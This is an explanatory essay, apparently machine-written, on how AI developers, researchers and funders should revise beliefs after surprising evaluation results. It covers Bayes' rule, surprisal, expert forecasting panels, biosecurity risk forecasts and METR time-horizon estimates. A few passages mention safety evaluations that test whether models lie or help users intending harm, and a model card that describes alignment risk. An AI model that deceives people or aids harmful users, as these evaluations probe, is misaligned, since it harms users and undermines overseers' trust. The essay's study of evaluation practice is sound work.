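# How AI developers and funders update beliefs after surprising evaluation results

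## Evaluations, expectations and what makes a result surprising

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, outside researchers run them to compare models and track progress, and funders read the scores. Sometimes a score is far from what its readers expected, and they have to decide how much to change their beliefs. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, sets a standard for how much evidence should change a belief. It is harder to establish whether people in AI come close to that standard, because few researchers have measured belief revision inside AI laboratories or foundations. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from economists and psychologists who studied how other groups respond to other kinds of news.

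### What evaluations test, and who acts on them

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as repairing a piece of software or answering questions about virology. Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. A safety evaluation measures how a system behaves, such as whether it lies or helps a user who clearly intends harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, makes much the same distinction between tests for dangerous capabilities and "alignment evaluations", which test a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

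The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, uses both kinds. It compares the model's scores with those of human experts and rival systems, then describes one test of honesty, which looked for answers that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Not everyone in the field uses the terms the same way. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts tests of dangerous capabilities as safety evaluations, which makes sense given their purpose, although such tests measure ability.

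Evaluations also differ in format. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) sorts capability evaluations by features such as the length of the tasks, their number, and whether the system works in a sandbox or among live users and services. They range from large suites of short tasks, scored as one percentage, to a single project that would take a person days or weeks, after which researchers read the logs of what the system did. People can forecast the percentage for a suite, but for a single project there is often little to forecast except success or failure.

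Developers, researchers and funders all hold beliefs that a surprising evaluation result could change. Developers must decide whether to go on training a model, whether to release it, and which safeguards to add. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that highly consequential release decisions rest partly on evaluations. Researchers choose which problems to study and which methods to trust, and many also have timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Funders include philanthropic foundations, which choose among grants, and investors, who choose how much computing power to pay for. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment on the bet that computing power will keep mattering. One unexpected result in a hacking test might therefore affect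 a product launch next week, a research agenda for the coming year and plans for a data centre that will stand for decades.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or two to three. Call the belief before the evidence the prior and the belief after it the posterior. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

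where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures the strength of a signal, a signal being any evidence that bears on a claim without settling it. Almost every benchmark score is a signal in this sense.

Suppose a researcher assigns a 40% probability to AI progress being on a fast trend and 60% to a slower one. A new model then gets a score that is three times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one. The prior odds of the fast trend are 2:3. Multiplying by three gives 6:3, or 2:1, so the researcher should now put the fast trend at about 67%.

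A colleague who started at 10% should apply the same factor of three and end at 25%, and someone who started at 90% should end at about 96%. All three have responded correctly to the same score, but they still disagree. An observer therefore needs a person's prior and a defensible likelihood ratio, as well as the posterior, to show that the person overreacted (revised by more than the rule prescribes) or underreacted (revised by less).

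### Measuring surprise

In ordinary speech "surprising" covers a good deal. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience and psychology and sorted them into four kinds. Some definitions measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Others measure the size of the resulting change in belief, or the probability that the world itself has changed, or they correct for how confident the observer was. For evaluation results the mismatch with a prediction is the most useful place to start, because anyone can compute it from a forecast on paper. The surprise of a result is

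surprise = −log₂(probability that the forecast gave the result),

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. An event with a forecast probability of 4% carries 4.6 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one more. As Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, explain, the engineer Myron Tribus named this quantity "surprisal".

The measure of surprise depends on how the forecaster groups the possible outcomes. Barto and colleagues retell an example in which a state lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 astonishes people, though it is exactly as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41. Similarly, any exact test score, such as 43.7%, was improbable beforehand, so a forecaster who computed surprise from exact scores would rate every result as very surprising. A usable forecast specifies a class of outcomes, such as "at least 40%", before anyone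 sees the score.

A public bet illustrates this measure of surprise. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave gold a 16% chance. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level result. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's description of the conditions, which were two exam sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. The result was a surprise of 3.6 bits for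 Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. The difference is exactly one bit, which is the credit Christiano had promised in advance to concede. If no system had won gold, Yudkowsky would have owed him about an eighth of a bit.

This arithmetic requires a written forecast. Being impressed afterwards is no substitute, because a gold medal can impress someone who had thought it quite likely. Memory is not much help either. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, replicated the finding that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more probable than people who do not. People's sense of surprise can also be inconsistent with their memory of the forecast. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recollection of their own expectations shifted towards what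 had happened by 7.2 points on average, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had before it occurred.

The economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) pointed out in *Predict science to improve science* that scientists often judge a new result by how surprising it is, but no systematic procedure records what they expected before the study. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts with results for 100 research projects. The average forecast predicted the effects fairly well but was too high, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Because these were forecasts of social-science results, the error rates may not carry over to AI evaluations, but they suggest that a large surprise is sometimes due more to an overconfident forecast than to anything unusual in the result.

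### Surprising results that should change nothing

Barto and colleagues use television static to distinguish surprise from learning. Each frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so its surprisal is very high, but the viewer soon stops learning anything from new frames. A result should change beliefs only if it is more probable under some competing hypotheses than under others.

The researcher with 40% on the fast trend might meet any of these invented results:

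| Chance on fast trend | Chance on slow trend | Overall chance | Surprise | Belief in fast trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 1.5 bits | 67% |
| 6% | 2% | 3.6% | 4.8 bits | 67% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 5.6 bits | 40% |

The most surprising of the three results should not change the researcher's beliefs about which trend is right, because it was equally improbable on both and so has a likelihood ratio of one. The result with a 36% chance is hardly surprising, but it should change her beliefs as much as the result with a 3.6% chance.

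Christiano's olympiad forecast is a real example of the same gap. Alongside the forecast, he wrote that if a system won gold, his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. In odds, that is a move from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of two. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, this ratio implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% likely if it was not. Gold would have surprised him in either case, so a 3.6-bit surprise warranted only a doubling of the odds. He also listed questions on which a gold medal would be very weak evidence, including whether extrapolating trends is a good way to forecast AI, because he saw almost no trend in this area to extrapolate.

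He admitted that his numbers were rough, and called the forecast a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. But writing down even rough numbers gave him a way to check whether a later revision was consistent, which most readers of a benchmark announcement don't have.

### When the surprise is about the test

A surprising score can also result from a problem with the measurement, a possibility set aside so far. For example, the answers may have leaked into the training data, or the grading script may have had a bug.

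Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a test is broken. The model then gets a result that would be 50% likely if the test were broken and 2% likely if it were sound. The prior odds that the test is broken are 1:19 and the likelihood ratio is 25, so the posterior odds are 25:19. The surprising result has raised the chance that the test is broken from 5% to 57% before anyone has inspected it.

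The same doubt makes the score weaker evidence about AI progress. One result in the table was 6% likely on the fast trend and 2% likely on the slow one. If there is also a 5% chance that the test is broken, and a broken test would produce that result half the time on either trend, the overall probabilities become 8.2% and 4.4%. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.9, and the researcher who would have gone from 40% to 67% should go only to 55%. A small doubt about the test matters this much because a working test was so unlikely to produce the result.

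*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) re-examines a published comparison of two web pages in which the new design appeared to raise the rate of sales or sign-ups by 337%. The counts were 3 out of 82 visitors on the old page and 12 out of 75 on the new one, and the difference passed the usual test of statistical significance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had been involved in tens of thousands of such experiments and had never seen an improvement near that size. They cite Twyman's law, a maxim from market research that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". They calculated that an experiment this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic effect. Even if a third of all new designs were improvements, a significant result from this experiment would be a false positive 63% of the time.

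That maxim suits a field in which real effects are small and experimenters can compare a result with thousands of earlier ones. AI evaluation is less settled, and large jumps in capability have been real often enough that disbelieving every remarkable score would have misled forecasters. Vivalt writes in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, published in The Conversation, that a result that surprises experts may point to a flaw in the study or, if the study was well designed and the finding replicates, may change how they understand the world.

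Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the testers drew out its performance is a claim about a testing configuration. Models that fail without tools often succeed with them. The evaluator METR found that, on certain tasks, such differences in set-up mattered much more than differences between successive model versions. A disappointing result may reflect a weak set-up, and a developer who reads it as weak ability will be surprised again at a worse time.

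### Believing and acting

Beliefs about capability concern what a system can do, while beliefs about safety concern how likely it is to cause serious harm, which also depends on its tendencies, users and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that capability results alone "cannot express risk".

The two beliefs can move in directions that seem contradictory. In April 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date on nearly every measure, but also as probably the greatest alignment-related risk it had released (reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that more capable models do more harm if they fail. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients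 in greater danger than a careless novice would. If a new model is half as likely to misbehave but would do three times the damage, the expected harm rises by half, which justifies more worry despite the better safety result.

A developer's actions depend on costs as well as beliefs. Suppose a safeguard reliably prevents a harm that would cost fifty times as much as the safeguard. Adding it is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than 2% likely. A developer should therefore keep the safeguard even if its estimate falls from 30% to 10%, but a rise of only two percentage points, from 1% to 3%, is enough to justify installing it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies in 2025 released models with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can add safeguards for this reason without believing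 that its model would help anyone build a weapon.

People can also believe the right thing and not act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists, among several ways an evaluation can fail, the case where the results are accurate but other priorities override them. An outsider who sees only a release date or a list of grants cannot distinguish this from a failure to update, because they cannot infer the probabilities behind the decision. They have to ask the people concerned, preferably before the result comes in, what they believe.

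## How the beliefs of researchers and funders are measured

For much of the twentieth century, economists were reluctant to ask people what they believed. They inferred beliefs from actions instead, because they considered actions better evidence than words. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this method fails when people act under uncertainty. A choice then depends on both what a person wants and what they expect, and many combinations of the two produce the same choice.

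One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that proposers care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, who differed in whether they cared about fairness and in which offers they expected the other player to accept. Four of the six offered exactly half, but two of those four cared only about their own money and offered half because they thought a lower offer was too likely to be rejected.

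A foundation's beliefs are similarly hard to infer from its grants. One programme officer may fund research on AI-enabled bioweapons because she thinks an attack is fairly likely, while another may think an attack is very unlikely but fund the same research because the harm would be so great.

Asking for opinions in words is only a partial improvement. Workers in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, say whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their jobs. Manski points out that people differ in what they mean by such phrases, and that one person may use the same phrase differently for different events. The options are also coarse, so a researcher whose confidence in a claim about AI rose from 60% to 80% might call it "fairly likely" both times.

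Stating beliefs as percentages puts everyone's answers on one scale. Researchers can compare the percentages with how often the events happen, and can use the laws of probability to check whether one person's answers are consistent. Applying Bayes' rule also requires numbers. There is some evidence that stated probabilities help predict behavior. In the 1960s, the economist F. Thomas Juster found that people's stated probabilities of buying a car or an appliance predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did.

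When Manski began collecting such data in the early 1990s, people answered about as willingly as they answered verbal questions, and they used the whole scale. Sceptics had told him that people would refuse to answer, or would say only 0, 50 or 100. Respondents usually rounded to the nearest 5%, and to the nearest 1% at the extremes, which is precise enough for a question about losing a job. But in AI the estimates that matter are sometimes fractions of a percent, and someone who rounds to whole numbers cannot report a fall from 0.3% to 0.2%.

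### Students before and after their grades

*Learning about academic ability and the college drop-out decision* (Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, 2009) is a good model for a study of belief revision. It followed the students who entered Berea College, a Kentucky college that educates students from low-income families, in 2001. Just before classes began, each student gave the percent chance that their first-term grade average would fall in each of several bands on a four-point scale. After receiving their grades, and just before the second term, students answered the same kind of question about that term. Of 420 entrants, 325 answered both times.

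On average, the students expected 3.22 in the first term and got 2.88. They then expected 3.14 for the second term, which closed about a quarter of the gap between expectation and result. Individual students revised their expectations by an average of 0.29 points, ignoring direction. The overall average fell by less because some students had done better than they expected and revised upwards. Before the first term, the students who went on to get the top third of grades expected only 0.08 points more than those who went on to get the bottom third. After they saw their grades, the difference was 0.50.

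Whether a quarter of the gap was the right amount depends on how much one term's grades reveal about a student's ability. A student who thinks luck plays a large part in grades should revise less after a bad term than one who thinks it plays almost none. Before the first term, the two economists had asked students how much they thought luck affected grades, and those who thought it mattered little did put more weight on their grades. This is the pattern Bayes' rule predicts, though the economists did not present it as a formal test of the rule.

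The economists also asked students to explain why their results differed from what they had expected. Students with the largest shortfalls attributed 55% of the gap, on average, to studying less than planned, and only 27% to weaker ability or preparation. They had planned to study 3.98 hours a day, but time diaries showed that they managed 3.07. Based on the economists' estimate of the effect of an hour of study, this difference explains about 26% of the shortfall, roughly half of what the students attributed to it. A developer who blames a disappointing score on a weak test set-up is making a similar claim, which an evaluator could check by improving the set-up and running the test again.

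The panel also recorded that 56 of the 325 students left before their second year. Among students with similar grades so far, those who expected worse grades in future were more likely to leave. This relationship disappeared when the economists replaced the students' own expectations with the ones a standard economic model would have assigned them. In the published version, also called *Learning about Academic Ability and the College Dropout Decision* (2012), they estimated that 40% fewer students would have dropped out between the first and second years if students had learned nothing about their grade performance.

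*A Major in Science?* (Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, 2013) uses surveys of 655 students from two entering years, taken about twelve times a year. On arrival, the students gave themselves an average 16% chance of finishing with a science degree, and 7% did so. They were too optimistic mostly because they overestimated how well they would do in science courses.

Three features of this design would matter just as much in a study of AI researchers. The students stated their beliefs before they saw the result, which ruled out hindsight bias. The college's records supplied correct answers to the questions. The students also said how much they trusted the signal. Without that information, an observer who sees a small revision cannot tell whether the person ignored the evidence or had good reason to think it noisy.

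The economists also surveyed the same people more than once, which is often not done in surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a large survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. The surveys did not re-interview a fixed panel, so some of the shift may be due to differences in who answered. According to the report, framing one definition in different ways can also move estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift between the two surveys.

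### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The closest AI counterpart to the Berea study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Twenty of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics, and a larger group from the general public. Participants receive a monthly survey and explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

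Most of the monthly surveys cover a new subject, and none repeated a question from the opening survey until spring 2026. The repeated question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is reserved for events on the order of the rise of humans. Panellists assigned each level a probability, with the total adding up to 100%, and the institute calculated each person's expected level as the probability-weighted average.

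According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Moving ten percentage points from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the millennium" raises a person's expected level by 0.20, so the average expert's revision was modest.

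About 74% of participants ended within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The averages again hide this movement because the large rises and falls nearly cancel out. They also treat every step on the scale as equal, though the step from credit cards to electricity is surely smaller than the step from agriculture to the rise of humans.

The upward shift is hard to attribute to any one result because nine months had passed. In that time, models had improved on many tests, companies had put them to new uses, and panellists had presumably read one another's arguments and the news. The question is also about impact on society, which depends on adoption and regulation as well as capability. A person could be astonished by a benchmark score and leave their 2040 forecast unchanged because they expect hospitals and governments to adopt the technology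 slowly.

New evidence arrived while the second survey was open, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate. At 80% success, Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, compared with a best figure of an hour and a half when the survey opened. People who had already answered could not have taken this result into account, so comparing early answers with late ones would come closer to isolating its effect. However, people who answer at the last minute may differ from those who answer promptly, and some late respondents may not have heard the news.

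Some of the change in answers may not reflect learning. People often give different answers to the same hard question when asked twice in one week, even with no news in between. Those whose first answer was unusually high or low for them also tend to drift back towards their usual view. Measuring how much of the 15% and the 11% is noise of this kind would require asking some panellists again after a gap too short for much to have happened. The 264 are also only about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters in the original panel. If people who find AI less interesting are quicker to stop answering, those who remain may be the ones most inclined to revise upwards.

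### A question about the panel instead of the world

LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low, though everyone can agree on the actual scores. Broader questions are harder to settle, and the institute's method of settling them caused a dispute.

In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that, by 2030, the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The experts had actually answered a different question, which was what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match at the end of 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two questions have different correct answers.

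Suppose, adapting titotal's figures, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and slower progress 77%. She thinks 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it came, and that 20% would call progress rapid even if it was slower. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is her best answer if the scoring rule penalises the square of her error, as LEAP's does. If it penalised the absolute error, she should say 20%, the share in the more likely case. Both figures differ from the 23% she believes. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

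The institute corrected its wording, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. Its researchers also defended the approach, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and that a panel vote gives forecasters a definite outcome to predict. They added that each of the report's main findings rested on several questions. Both points are fair, but a forecast that is easy to score is of limited use if nobody knows which belief it expresses. The best solution seems to be titotal's suggestion to ask forecasters for the plain probability as well as an answer to a question that can be scored.

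By spring 2026 the institute was asking the panel a better version of the question. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would one day agree that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work) exists. The answers are now probabilities, but they still combine each panellist's view about AI with their view about the panel.

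### Asking in advance what a result would change

Researchers can link a belief to a particular result by asking about the result before it happens. In a conditional forecast, a person estimates how likely an event is, and then how likely it would be if a test came out a certain way, as Christiano did for the olympiad. The difference between the two estimates is how much the person expects the result to change their belief, recorded before anyone has a result to defend or explain away.

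The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, used this method with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Under that assumption, the median rose to 1.5%.

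The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about five, so the experts were treating the test result as fairly strong evidence of danger. Their two numbers also allow the sort of consistency check that Manski had in mind. The overall risk is the average of the risk if AI passes the test and the risk if it does not, weighted by the probability of each. Anyone who holds both numbers can therefore give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians from a group need not fit together as neatly as one person's answers, but the experts' forecasts did fit this limit. The condition placed the result in early 2026, and most participants did not expect it until after 2030.

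The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who held the median views and stood by them should then have raised the 2028 estimate fivefold.

A later survey suggests, but does not establish, that experts did not change their forecasts as much as they had said they would. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. Perhaps people respond more strongly to an imagined result than to a real one. But the later survey had a different mix of participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The earlier experts may also have been reacting to what the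 condition implied about AI in general, since passing a test in 2026 that they expected AI to pass after 2030 would mean that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. Only asking the original 68 participants again could have settled the question.

Conditional forecasts can also cover responses to a result. The median expert in the 2025 study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. This fell to 0.4% with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The second comparison may be more useful to a developer or funder, since it gives some idea of how much spending on these measures would reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this kind because decision-makers cannot learn from a probability alone whether their actions would change it.

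### Before and after one surprising trial

Of the researchers discussed here, Parry and colleagues also came closest to repeating the Berea design with an AI result. The non-profit Active Site was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, the 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group, so the trial detected no benefit from AI.

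Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This study compares the same people's forecasts before and after a known result that surprised most of them. It does not show why nearly half kept their forecasts unchanged. They may have clung to their old view, or they may have reasoned, sensibly, that a trial of 2025 models reveals little about the models of 2028. It would have helped to ask how far they trusted the trial as a guide to outbreak risk, like the question about luck at Berea. Parry and colleagues did ask about hypothetical future trials, and the median risk estimate roughly doubled when forecasters supposed that AI raised novices' success rate fivefold. So the forecasters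 regarded such trials as evidence, though weaker evidence than the experts in the earlier study considered the virology test to be.

The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions before they answered again, and their estimates of outbreak risk converged. Some may have been influenced more by the group than by the trial result. A comparison group that saw the other forecasts without the trial result would have separated the two influences.

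### Inside laboratories and foundations

None of these studies followed people whose job was to act on the result. LEAP includes some employees of leading AI companies, but its questions are about the world at large, and it does not record what those employees then recommended at work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, helped to pay for LEAP, but the forecasts it received were other people's, and its own staff's beliefs were not recorded. No AI laboratory or foundation appears to have published a panel survey of its own staff's beliefs before and after an evaluation. Such data on organisations were long scarce even in economics. In 2004 Manski knew of only one survey that had asked firms for probabilities, which covered Italian manufacturers' expectations of demand for their products.

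Beliefs are hard to measure partly for practical reasons. Engineers test a model repeatedly during development, so many of them have a fair idea of the score by the time of the formal evaluation, and a forecast made then is too late to count as a prior. Staff may also hesitate to write down a 10% chance that their product is dangerous in a document that a regulator or court might later read. And an organisation has no single belief to record. The evaluation team may revise its beliefs sharply while the executives who decide on the release hardly change theirs, so a useful panel would have to ask both.

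## How much a single benchmark score should change a belief

The odds form of Bayes' rule suits claims that are either true or false, but many beliefs about AI are estimates of a quantity, such as the length of task a new model can complete. A benchmark score measures that quantity with some error, so the updated estimate should usually fall between the earlier estimate and the score.

If the reader's uncertainty and the measurement error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

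new estimate = old estimate + w × (score − old estimate),

where the weight on the new score is

w = prior variance / (prior variance + measurement variance).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. When the score is as uncertain as the reader's earlier belief, w, the weight on the score, is a half, and the reader should move halfway from that belief to the score. When the score's standard deviation is twice the reader's, its variance is four times as large and w falls to a fifth. Variance neglect is the habit of giving an imprecise estimate nearly as much weight as a precise one, which means using much the same w for every score.

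### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 12-hour estimate

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, published predictions for the year. The best model on METR's software tasks at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR, where she now worked, had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

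Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, a five-hour horizon would grow to roughly 6.5 hours in two and a half months, so the new estimate was nearly double what the trend implied.

Because horizons grow by multiples, the formula works best on their logarithms. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader expected 6.5 hours with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural-log scale. She was then 95% sure that the true figure lay between about 3 and 14 hours. METR's interval implies a measurement error of about 0.64, since the logs of 5.3 and 66 are 2.52 apart and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations. The weight is

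w = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.64²) ≈ 0.28.

The natural log of 12 is 0.61 above the natural log of 6.5. Moving the old estimate of 6.5 hours 28% of that distance multiplies it by 1.19, which brings it to about 7.7 hours.

This is an approximation, because METR's interval is lopsided even on a log scale. Its upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, while its lower end is the central estimate divided by 2.3. A reader who suspects that 12 hours is too high cares mostly about the lower side, where the error is nearer 0.42. Using that figure raises the weight to 0.48 and the new estimate to 8.7 hours. Someone with a vaguer prior, with a spread of 0.8, should move to about 9.4 hours, but anyone who had any faith in the trend should have stopped short of 12.

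### From 24 hours to more than 100

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. If that forecast was roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, it gave 100 hours or more about a 1% chance. In March she guessed that the best horizon would be over 100 hours. A 19% rise, the size of the revision above, would have taken her January median from 24 hours to about 28.

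She had changed her mind about the speed of progress as well as the current level. Getting from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, about twice the long-run pace.

One noisy score is poor evidence of such a change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. For a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the tenfold trend predicts about 8.1 hours and the older trend predicts 6.5. With the spreads used above, an estimate of 12 hours is only about 1.2 times as likely on the faster trend. A reader who had given the faster trend a 40% chance should have raised that to 45%. The two trends imply similar values for February, but roughly 60 hours and 20 hours by the end of the year.

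So most of Cotra's revision had to come from other evidence, and she said she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. The 12-hour estimate is based partly on these results, so treating both as separate evidence counts the same successes twice. The task counts don't depend on a fitted curve, but 14 out of 19 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 51% to 88%.

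The large software projects are more independent evidence. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a huge game, projects that Cotra thought would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most observers expected. However, people publicise such projects when they succeed, and these had extremely precise specifications. Cotra thought agents already had time horizons above 100 hours on work specified that precisely, but she noted that METR's tasks leave more for the agent to figure out.

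Cotra also had an argument that didn't depend on any new measurement. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually breaks into smaller pieces. An agent that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by assigning pieces to other agents. She expected this to work only partly, because splitting up a project well may itself take months. If she was right, though, horizons could grow faster once they reached a few weeks.

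Later measurements support her view of the pace better than her figure of 100 hours. In June, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reported results on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged the result roughly on trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, the best models could now complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

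If that work week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January. On a log scale, it is closer to her old median of 24 hours than to 100. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 7.7 hours in February would grow to about 44 hours nine months later, while one of 12 hours would grow to 68. The first result is closer to 40, which is consistent with Opus 4.6's score being partly luck and progress having really sped up. But "about a work week" is imprecise, and the new suite differs too much from the old one for the comparison to be conclusive.

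### How METR calculates a time horizon

The suite behind the 12-hour estimate has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

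probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, h was 12 hours but the 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, because its success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. METR gets the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time.

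### Where the error comes from

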